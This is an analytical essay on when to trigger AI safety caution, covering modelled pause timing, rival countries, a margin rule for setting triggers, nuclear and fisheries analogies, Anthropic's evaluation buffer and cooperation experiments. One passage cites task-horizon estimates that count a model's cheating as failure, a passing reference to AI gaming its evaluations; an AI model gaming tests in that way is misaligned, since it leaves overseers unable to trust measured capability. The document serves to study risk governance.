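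The scenario's 75 per cent risk at full speed and 40 per cent risk with caution are the AI Futures Project's estimates, which Gan used as inputs. Gan treated the government cap behind the 40 per cent figure as a 12-month pause at the start, with computing power frozen and safety research continuing at its usual share. Gan chose the value of m that made the risk under this pause 40 per cent. Citing the paper as evidence that such a pause reduces the risk to 40 per cent would therefore be circular.

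The paper's formulas show how that result changes if the same pause starts later or if danger is distributed differently along the capability index. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger at full speed comes in the upper half of the index. The table adds scenarios in which that share is a half or nine tenths. Every column has a 75 per cent risk without a pause, the same value of m, and frozen computing power during the pause.

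| Pause starts | Capability index | Half of danger in upper half | Three quarters (Gan) | Nine tenths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 0 | 43% | 40% | 39% |
| Month 12 | 0.29 | 64% | 52% | 44% |
| Month 15 | 0.49 | 76% | 67% | 55% |
| Month 16 | 0.60 | 81% | 77% | 68% |
| Month 17 | 0.75 | 88% | 90% | 89% |

In Gan's column, delaying the pause by 17 months raises the probability of catastrophe by 50 percentage points, and almost half of that increase comes in the last two months. Across the rows, the location of danger changes the result by 20 or 21 points if the pause starts at month 12 or 15, but by only four points if it starts immediately and two if it starts at month 17. A very early or very late pause counts as such on all three curves, but a forecaster can't judge the timing of one in between without knowing where the danger lies.

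A pause at month 17 is worse than no pause because it leaves a highly dangerous model in use for another year. If the developer withdrew that model during the pause and safety research continued just as well without it, the probability in Gan's column would be 62 per cent instead of 90. A forecaster who refers to a "pause" should therefore say whether it covers existing models as well as new ones.

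Gan also gives month 12.8 as the latest start at which a 12-month pause still reduces risk, but under quite different conditions, where safety research achieves nothing and computing power keeps growing during the pause. When development resumes, the developer has more computing power and moves through the later, more dangerous stages faster, so each model spends less time in use. A pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by about five percentage points, while one at month 15 raises it by about eight. If rapid catch-up brought dangers of its own, even the early pause might not help.

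A pause can also start too early. If safety research became three times as productive over the scenario, and half of what researchers learned at the start no longer applied by the end, the best time to start a 12-month pause that moved all research computing to safety would be month 9.2. The risk would then be 27 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for an immediate pause. Starting nine months too early adds only about three percentage points of risk, far less than starting a few months too late adds in the table.

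How a developer uses a delay can matter as much as when it starts. Gan compares several policies that each delay development by up to a year. In one, the developer spends the first year entirely on safety research, then follows its original development path while putting all spare computing power into safety. This lowers the risk to 2 per cent. Another policy slows development only when the monthly danger reaches a ceiling, and it leaves a risk of 64.5 per cent. The ceiling is a caution trigger based on risk, and it first takes effect at month 13.1, when capability is already growing quickly.

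### When a rival is developing AI too

Gan's paper on agreements adds a second country, six months behind the first. The risk is 80 per cent if both race. A 12-month pause lowers it to 29 per cent if only the leader pauses, or 27 per cent if both do. These figures assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from both countries, perhaps by using its AI defensively.

That assumption matters far more when the pause is longer. With a 24-month pause in both countries, the risk is 7 per cent if the first country to finish development ends the danger, but 79 per cent if each country remains dangerous until it finishes its own development. The trigger and the danger curve are the same in both cases, so the length and timing of the pause don't explain the difference.

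The rival can also reverse the effect of a safety rule. The monthly ceiling reduces the leader's own risk from 75 to 65 per cent if the rival is ignored, but raises the global risk from 80 to 97 per cent if the rival is racing. The ceiling slows the leader late in the scenario, when AI is already very capable, which gives the rival time to catch up while both are at their most dangerous.

An agreement may also end before the planned pause does. In Gan's main example, both countries find it worthwhile to pay for enough monitoring only until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents any agreement. The values each country places on survival and control are invented, so these are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last.

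When Gan instead uses the scenario's own, much higher risks, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a secret breach by racing, so its threat to restart is not credible until safety research has made a race more survivable. An early trigger could therefore fail to produce lasting caution, even though starting early looks best when there is no rival.

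### Do any of these models test both levels?

None of these models varies the caution trigger and the danger threshold together and reports how the probability changes. Gan comes closest by rerunning several rules with some of the danger moved to the period after the scenario ends. But each pause in that comparison begins at the best possible time, so the results don't cover badly timed pauses.

The general claim that a small shift in either level can greatly change an estimate therefore rests on the derivation from the net margin. The table of later pauses agrees with the claim but is not independent evidence, because it uses Gan's formulas and guesses about danger. A better test would start with a model that does not assume a steep danger curve, vary both levels over plausible ranges, and keep everything else fixed.

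### Are these probabilities too unreliable to inform policy?

Some critics argue that governments should not use probabilities of AI catastrophe. An insurer can price fire cover because many houses have burned down, and an engineer can estimate a bridge's chance of failure from well-tested physics. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no similar record of past cases and no tested theory, so they have to rely on judgement, which is very hard to check. After another year without a catastrophe, a forecaster who said 1 per cent and one who said 40 per cent would both still look reasonable. A government that imposed costly rules based on either number could not show the public why it had chosen that one.

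The models give the critics some support. Answers from 42 survey respondents produce an estimate of 1.6, 18.7 or 23.2 per cent, depending on how an analyst combines them. Gan describes the numbers in the scenario as judgements rather than estimates. Even the direction of a policy's effect can depend on a technical choice. If safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes and the danger of unprotected AI stays the same, the monthly ceiling lowers the risk from 94 to 88 per cent. If the analyst halves research productivity but adjusts that danger to keep the full-speed risk at 75 per cent, the ceiling raises the risk from 75 to 82 per cent.

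The best reply is that governments have to decide when to act whether or not they use a probability. Waiting for proof of danger is also a gamble, because it works only if there is still time to respond. A model can help with that decision when its results support the same choice across a wide range of probabilities. If the full-speed risk in the table were 10 per cent instead of 75, Gan's column would give about 4 per cent for an immediate pause, 5 per cent for one at month 12 and 16 per cent for one at month 17. A pause would still stop helping at month 15.9, because scaling down all the danger reduces the benefit and harm of pausing by the same proportion.

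Growiec and Prettner's case for spending more on safety does not need a high probability of catastrophe, so it allows a similar defence. A critic could answer that if even a very small probability justifies heavy spending, the estimate has little effect on the decision, and the same argument could support spending on almost any imaginable disaster.

The critics are right that a government should not base a law on a headline probability alone. Their objection is weaker against using models to compare policies, provided the result holds when the doubtful inputs change. For the timing of a pause, the most important doubtful inputs are how quickly danger rises with capability and how much safety research reduces that danger. Both are guesses now, but researchers can gather evidence on them before a catastrophe, for example by testing whether protections developed on one model still work on its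 successors.

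## How far below the danger threshold should a trigger be set?

A government that doesn't know where danger begins can still decide how large a chance of acting too late it will accept, and work back from that to a trigger. The chance that caution comes too late is Φ(−μ/s), where μ is the average net margin and s is the spread. To keep that chance at 5 per cent or less, μ must be at least 1.645 spreads above zero. Other chances need other multiples, and z stands for whichever multiple applies. Since μ is the average danger threshold minus the average trigger minus the overshoot, the rule for setting a trigger is:

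D − T ≥ gL + zs

The safety buffer therefore has to cover the overshoot, gL, plus an allowance for error, zs. In the earlier example, a three-month lag gives an overshoot of 0.75 doublings. The standard deviations are 1.5 doublings for both levels, so s is 2.12 doublings and the allowance for error is 1.645 × 2.12, or 3.49 doublings. The trigger should therefore lie 4.2 doublings, or about 17 months of growth, below the expected danger threshold.

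If the expected threshold is 160 hours, the trigger should be at 8.5 hours. Someone who knew both levels exactly could wait until 95 hours, so more than four-fifths of the buffer, measured in doublings, comes from uncertainty and the rest from the lag. METR's estimates put Claude Opus 4.5 at 5.3 hours and GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure. A developer who accepted the numbers in this example should have begun serious caution between those two models.

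The table shows how the trigger changes with the accepted chance of being late. As before, r is 2 per cent and q is 40 per cent.

| Accepted chance of being late | Trigger | Time before expected danger | Headline probability | Break-even cost of one more doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27.6 hours | 10 months | 9.6% | 5.0% of the loss |
| 10% | 14.5 hours | 14 months | 5.8% | 3.1% |
| 5% | 8.5 hours | 17 months | 3.9% | 1.8% |
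| 1% | 3.1 hours | 23 months | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0 hour | 29 months | 2.0% | 0.06% |

The bottom row is the least reliable because it depends on the far tail of the normal curve. With the fat-tailed curve from the earlier comparison, the allowance for error at a 5 per cent chance of being late shrinks from 3.5 doublings to 2.9, but at 0.1 per cent it grows from 6.6 to 12.5. An allowance of 12.5 doublings would put the trigger at a task horizon of about one minute, which AI passed years ago. Nobody has the evidence to choose between the curves that far out, so no developer can credibly promise to keep the chance of being late to one in a thousand.

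Faster growth lowers the trigger, but it shortens the time available by a larger proportion. At one doubling every 196 days, the 5 per cent rule puts the trigger at 10.3 hours, about 25 months before expected danger. At one doubling every 89 days, it puts the trigger at 7.0 hours, 13 months before expected danger.

### The cost of acting early

Each extra doubling of buffer starts caution four months sooner, and beyond the overshoot each one lowers the headline probability by less than the one before. In this example the first doubling lowers it by 6.9 percentage points, the fourth by 1.9 and the sixth by 0.3. The last column of the table gives the break-even cost per doubling, as a share of the loss from a catastrophe. A slightly larger buffer is worthwhile only if it costs less than this. The break-even cost is (q − r)φ(z)/s, where φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z. A government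 that accepts a 5 per cent chance of being late is acting as if four more months of caution cost about 1.8 per cent as much as a catastrophe.

The right buffer therefore depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Anthropic's 2023 policy used the term for thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the loss is $300 billion, the break-even cost in the 5 per cent row is about $5.5 billion per doubling. Four months of serious caution across the whole industry could plausibly cost more than that. If it did, a government that cared only about losses of this size should set a higher trigger.

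The formula gives a very different answer when the catastrophe is human extinction. About 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI could prevent every death, a four-month delay would lead to about 20 million deaths, or about 0.25 per cent of the world's population. Even on this extreme assumption, the formula supports a buffer wide enough to keep the chance of being late to about half of one per cent. This calculation counts only people alive today, and including future generations would support an even wider buffer.

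Some precautions are also more burdensome than others. A filter against weapons advice lets development continue, so starting it a year early means running it for an extra year and wrongly refusing some questions. A halt delays everything that better models would have done. It is also hard to tell whether a halt was needed, because it stops capability from reaching the level at which anyone could see the danger. A developer can therefore set a low trigger for less burdensome measures and a higher one for more burdensome measures. In the example, it might monitor all its AI agents from a horizon of three hours and halt development only at 28 hours.

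Early caution can also lose support. Under the 5 per cent rule, caution takes effect 14 months before danger on average, and at least 28 months before in one case out of 20. People who have lived under restrictions for two years without seeing the danger may conclude that the trigger was wrong and raise it, perhaps shortly before the danger arrives. This is less of a problem for measures that few people notice.

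### A firm commitment allows a later trigger

T in the rule is the capability level at which people really act, which may not be the level in their policy. A company that usually argues for four months before acting has to set its written trigger one doubling lower. If outsiders can't predict what the company will do, σT (the standard deviation of the trigger) is large and the buffer has to be wider.

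| Standard deviation of the trigger | Spread, s | Trigger needed for a 5% chance of being late |
|---|---|---|
| 3 doublings | 3.4 doublings | 2.1 hours |
| 1.5 doublings | 2.1 doublings | 8.5 hours |
| 0.5 doublings | 1.6 doublings | 15.7 hours |
| 0 | 1.5 doublings | 17.2 hours |

A company that replaced a vague promise with a completely firm one could move its trigger from 8.5 to 17.2 hours without increasing risk. The difference is about four months of development, which gives even an impatient company a reason to commit. Most of the gain comes from reducing σT to half a doubling, so the commitment does not have to be completely firm.

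To make a commitment firm, a company needs a test with a clear result, enough money to survive a delay, and someone outside who can object if it does nothing. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could support a pause in training. Because Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in 2026, a forecaster should expect it to act later on average and be less certain about when it will act.

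A flexible trigger can be better than a firm one if it moves with the danger threshold. In the example, a correlation of 0.5 between the trigger and the danger threshold gives the same spread as a trigger that never moves, and a correlation of 0.9 allows a trigger as high as 44 hours. But a company that asks for flexibility on these grounds needs to show that it will act earlier when the danger is closer. Flexibility that only lets it act later under commercial pressure makes both the spread and the average trigger worse.

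### How nuclear regulators set a margin

Nuclear power stations face the same problem many times over. Instruments measure quantities such as pressure, and an automatic system takes protective action when a reading reaches a setpoint. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) explains how operators should choose these setpoints.

The guide separates two distances that the margin rule adds together. The plant must not exceed the "safety limit". To keep it within that limit, protective action must start by the time the plant reaches a lower level, the "analytical limit". The distance between these limits serves the same purpose as the overshoot. The setpoint is lower still, and its distance from the analytical limit allows for instrument errors, as zs does.

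Operators have to estimate each random, independent source of error so that the allowance covers it with 95 per cent probability at 95 per cent confidence. The confidence requirement exists because a standard deviation calculated from a few measurements may be too small. If errors are normally distributed and only one direction is dangerous, the multiplier in standard statistical tables rises from 1.645 to about 2.9 with ten measurements and about 4.2 with five. In the AI example, a spread of 2.12 doublings calculated from five measurements would require an allowance of 8.9 doublings instead of 3.5.

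The guide also covers drift, the tendency of an instrument to become less accurate after calibration. In its example, a manufacturer promises drift of no more than 0.25 per cent in six months, but the operator recalibrates only every 24 months. If the drift always goes in the same direction, the four periods add up to 1 per cent. If it is random, some of it cancels, and taking the square root of the sum of the squares gives 0.5 per cent. The same difference matters if the danger threshold moves between AI evaluations. If attackers' tools lower it by 0.3 doublings every six months, it falls by 1.2 doublings in two years. Random changes of that size would usually leave it within about 0.6 doublings of where it started.

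The industry objected to an earlier draft of the guide in the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1141* (2014), arguing that the draft allowed only a 2.5 per cent chance of exceeding the analytical limit, when a method the regulator had already approved allowed 5 per cent. The lower figure comes from an interval that contains 95 per cent of normally distributed errors and leaves 2.5 per cent on each side. Because an instrument error is dangerous on only one side, the approved method allowed the full 5 per cent there. In the AI example, moving from 5 to 2.5 per cent would lower the trigger from 8.5 hours to 5.3, a difference equal to almost three months of growth.

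The institute also argued that the size of the error doesn't determine the width of the margin, because an operator can set the margin at any number of standard deviations. With AI, too, researchers can try to estimate the standard deviation, s, but the number of standard deviations, z, depends on how much risk people will accept, which no measurement can settle.

Some companies described the problems an unnecessarily wide margin would cause them. NuScale Power, a reactor developer, warned that applying the 95 per cent criterion to emergency procedures could make operators act prematurely, and wanted those procedures to use best estimates. Duke Energy, which runs nuclear plants, pointed out that overestimating drift reduces the range in which a plant can operate. Overestimating drift can also hide a failing instrument, because a large error then looks normal. These companies have an interest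 in looser rules, but the argument about hidden faults doesn't depend on it.

### How fisheries scientists set a margin

Fisheries scientists set a margin above a limit, because for them danger lies in having too few fish. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) defines a limit, Blim, as the weight of spawning fish below which a stock produces fewer young. ICES (2017) also uses precautionary levels to judge the state of a stock. The precautionary level for spawning fish, Bpa, is:

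Bpa = Blim × exp(1.645σ)

Here σ is the standard error of the logarithm of the estimated stock, and exp converts a difference between logarithms into a ratio. Magnusson explains in *Bpa from Blim* that comparing a stock estimate with this level shows whether scientists can be at least 95 per cent sure that the stock is above the limit. The formula includes the allowance zs from the margin rule but no term for the lag.

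When fisheries scientists lack a reliable σ, they often multiply the limit by 1.4, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.2. A spread of 2.12 doublings equals a σ of 1.47, more than seven times as large, and the fisheries formula would give a factor of 11. An AI developer who copied the factor of 1.4 would leave a buffer of only half a doubling.

Even for fish, this margin may be too narrow. The formula allows for error in the estimated size of today's stock but treats the limit as known. *Workshop on ICES reference points* (Lordan, Orio and colleagues, 2022) discusses a review of 79 stocks. Scientists had set the limit for 32 of them at the smallest stock size ever observed, and had derived it from that size for ten more. Such a limit reflects how heavily people have fished in the past and may have little to do with biology. For herring west of Scotland, one method gives a limit nine times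 as high as another, so the choice of method can matter far more than the 1.4-fold margin.

AI forecasters could make a similar mistake by placing the danger threshold just above the best model that has not yet caused a catastrophe. The threshold would then rise with every release, whether or not the real danger was any further away.

ICES also requires that the recommended rate of fishing have no more than a 5 per cent chance of taking a stock below its limit. For some stocks, natural variation alone carries a higher risk, so the rule would forbid fishing and the risk would still exceed 5 per cent. Lordan and colleagues report a suggestion to allow 5 per cent of additional risk instead. The equivalent in AI is r, the risk that remains with safeguards in force. If r is 2 per cent, no trigger can bring the headline probability down to 1 per cent, so a government that wants 1 per cent has to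 improve the safeguards.

A trigger set too close to a limit leaves little room for a gradual response. In fisheries, scientists recommend less fishing once a stock falls below a trigger. If the limit is only slightly lower, a small decline in the stock forces a large cut in fishing and leaves the stock little time to respond. A narrow buffer in AI would have the same effect. A developer that waited until just before the danger threshold would have to introduce all of its caution at once, while a wider buffer would let it start with cheaper steps.

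### What AI developers cannot measure

In both fields, people can measure much of what the margins depend on. Technicians can check the same sensor repeatedly against a known pressure. Fisheries scientists have decades of data from catches and surveys, and some stocks have passed through dangerous levels while being monitored. Lordan and colleagues describe research on cod off southern Newfoundland which estimated that the population's ability to recover began to weaken at 44 to 46 per cent of its largest size. The researchers could estimate this level because their data included years when the population was above it and years when it was below.

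AI developers have no such record. They can test their models and rehearse a response to see how long it takes. But as far as anyone knows, no model has crossed the danger threshold for catastrophe, so they can't estimate σD from past crossings. The figure of 1.5 doublings in the example is a judgement. Another difference is that a reactor's protective system acts automatically, while an AI company's executives have to meet and decide.

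When there is too little data, the nuclear guide requires operators to choose a bounding value large enough to cover the error and to document their reasons. An AI developer could likewise publish the lowest level at which it thinks danger could plausibly begin, defend that choice, and set its trigger below that level by the overshoot. If the lowest plausible level were 20 hours, a three-month lag would put the trigger at about 12 hours. Critics could then dispute a specific claim instead of an invented standard deviation, though the lowest plausible level is also a judgement.

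Even with good data, operators can set triggers badly. The NRC acknowledges that plants have had operating problems because they allowed too little for drift and changing conditions. Some operators who introduced formal calculations found that the results conflicted with the setpoints in their calibration procedures.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

In September 2023 Anthropic designed its tests to detect warning signs before models reached the level of concern, and aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the warning signs and that level. It would test whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools.

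In the worst case, a model would cross the warning level just after one test, and its effective compute would grow fourfold before the next. It would then need 1.5 times as much effective compute (6 ÷ 4) to reach the level of concern. That increase takes about 67 days if effective compute grows ninefold in a year, but it can happen faster within a single training run. A run at constant speed that reaches the fourfold point on day 40 will reach the sixfold point on day 60, so evaluators would have 20 days to finish their tests if training continued.

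At ninefold growth a year, effective compute doubles about 3.2 times, close to the task horizon's three doublings a year in the worked examples. If effective compute and the task horizon keep that relation, the sixfold buffer equals about 2.4 doublings of the task horizon. If Anthropic acts exactly at its trigger and stops training at once, and the only uncertainty is a σD of 1.5 doublings, the chance that a model is already dangerous would be about 5 per cent if it was tested just as it reached the warning level. The chance would be about 36 per cent if its effective compute had grown fourfold past that level before the test. The buffer was therefore a reasonable size for either uncertainty about the danger threshold or the gap between tests, but too small for both at their worst.

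If a test was positive and the next level's security measures were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue training. If they weren't ready, it would pause and investigate, and could resume after showing that the tests had been too sensitive or putting the measures in place. If a model had already passed the level of concern, Anthropic would immediately restrict access to it, and its leaders would consider deleting it. The company also counted a model as dangerous if extra work, at less than 1 per cent of the cost of training it, could make it dangerous. This allowed for the possibility that a thief might improve a stolen model.

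The arrangement depended on tests that could detect when a model was a factor of six away from danger. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that its tests in one domain had not been designed for this. It wrote that its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions", so it had relied on observations and rough estimates. Anthropic considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said numerical predictions might become necessary.

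Anthropic reported other shortfalls at the same time. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and it responded by extending the interval from three months to six to give staff time to do the tests properly. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it triples in six months. Some tests had also left out basic ways of getting better answers from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought the omission had probably not hidden much capability. But if these methods were worth a 1.5-fold increase in effective compute, leaving them out would use up all the safety margin left after a fourfold gap between tests.

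Since rewriting the policy in February 2026, Anthropic has published safety goals and risk reports that quantify the risk from all its deployed models. Its public summaries of the rewritten policy and its later revisions do not mention a sixfold buffer or any other numerical distance. A risk report can cover safeguards and attackers, which effective compute does not measure. But it mainly assesses models that a company has already built, while a buffer limits how close the next model may come to danger. Both face the difficulty that Anthropic admitted in 2024, because nobody can judge how much room is left without some idea of where danger begins.

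### Do groups leave a margin?

When several developers share a danger, each bears the burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. In Barrett and Dannenberg's poker-chip game, eight of ten groups avoided the loss when they knew the exact threshold, but none did when it could be anywhere from 140 to 160 chips.

The break-even width, beyond which they had predicted that cooperation would fail, comes from this formula:

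X / (cB − b) = 15 / (1 − 0.05) = 15.8 chips

X is the €15 that each student would lose, cB is the €1 price of an expensive chip, and b is the €0.05 that every chip returned to each student. Buying one fewer chip saves a student €0.95 and raises the chance of the loss by one divided by the width of the range in chips. The saving equals the increase in expected loss when the range is 15.8 chips wide.

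For the group as a whole, a chip has a net cost of only €0.50, because it returns €0.05 to each of ten people, and it protects all ten from losing €15. Buying it is worthwhile in any range up to 300 chips wide, which is more than the 200 chips the group could buy in total. All the groups that failed would have been better off reaching the top of the range.

The students could also pledge in advance how many chips they would buy, but these pledges became less reliable as uncertainty grew. When the students knew the threshold, 98 per cent bought at least as many as they had pledged. This fell to 55 per cent when they knew only that it lay between 140 and 160, and to 18 per cent when the range was 100 to 200. If AI developers behave similarly, uncertainty about the danger threshold would also make it harder to predict when they will act. The margin rule would then underestimate the buffer unless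 a forecaster increased σT along with σD.

Penalties could move the dividing line. If each student stood to lose €30 instead of €15, the predicted line would be 31.6 chips, and cooperation would be possible even for the range from 135 to 165. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend this general kind of enforcement and cite the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. For AI, a government could fine developers that pass an agreed trigger without safeguards, or pay part of the cost of caution.

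### Groups aim for the middle of the range

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* describes a longer game, in which 240 people played in groups of six. Each person had $40 and could contribute to a common fund over ten rounds. If the fund fell short of the threshold, everyone lost 90 per cent of the money they had left. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Two other sets of groups began with the wide range and received a narrower one halfway through.

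| What groups knew about the threshold | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84–$156 halfway | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108–$132 halfway | 61% |

The rise from 42 to 61 per cent after the precise warning was not statistically significant, with only ten groups of each kind. The groups given this warning contributed about $124 on average, close to the middle of the range, although they needed $132 to be safe. Only two of the ten contributed at least $132.

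The extra margin would have cost each person only $2. If everyone contributed $20, the group would reach $120 and have an even chance of avoiding the loss, leaving each person with $11 on average. If everyone contributed $22, each would keep $18 for certain. In terms of the margin rule, most groups behaved as if z were close to zero.

In Hurlstone and colleagues' later experiment, only 28 per cent of groups reached the new average of 150 tokens after a moderately precise warning that the threshold had risen, and 36 per cent after a very precise one. Of the groups that faced a wide range around 150 from the start, 28 per cent reached it. Even when groups knew from the start that the threshold was exactly 150, only 64 per cent reached it. Doing so took three-quarters of everyone's tokens, so certainty about the threshold may not be enough when caution requires people to give up so much.

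In that game, proposals and pledges made halfway through predicted what groups finally gave, but those made at the start did not. AI developers should probably renew their commitments whenever the evidence about danger changes. Forecasters estimating T should also give recent commitments more weight than old ones.

### How far do the games apply to AI?

The exact numbers do not carry over to AI. The dividing line of 15.8 chips follows from the prices and losses that Barrett and Dannenberg chose, and nobody can convert it into doublings. Hurlstone and colleagues warn that their amounts are extremely difficult to match even to the climate problem they had in mind.

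Some differences suggest that AI developers would do worse. The players knew the possible range of the threshold and the size of the loss, while developers disagree about both. No player could win anything by crossing the threshold, but a developer that goes further than its rivals may gain customers and investors. Generous players could also make up for selfish ones because the game pooled their contributions, but if any one developer can cause a catastrophe, extra caution by the others may not help.

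Other differences are more encouraging. The players were strangers who risked small sums and had no way to enforce a promise. Only a few companies are near the AI frontier, they deal with each other for years, and governments can inspect and punish them. An agreement with inspections and penalties could therefore succeed where the players failed.

Of these findings, the tendency to aim for the middle of the range seems the most likely to apply to AI, since most groups did it even when a small extra payment would have made them safe. If a regulator published only its best estimate of the danger threshold, developers might plan to stop just short of it. The regulator would do better to publish the trigger, with the buffer already subtracted, and attach the penalties to that.
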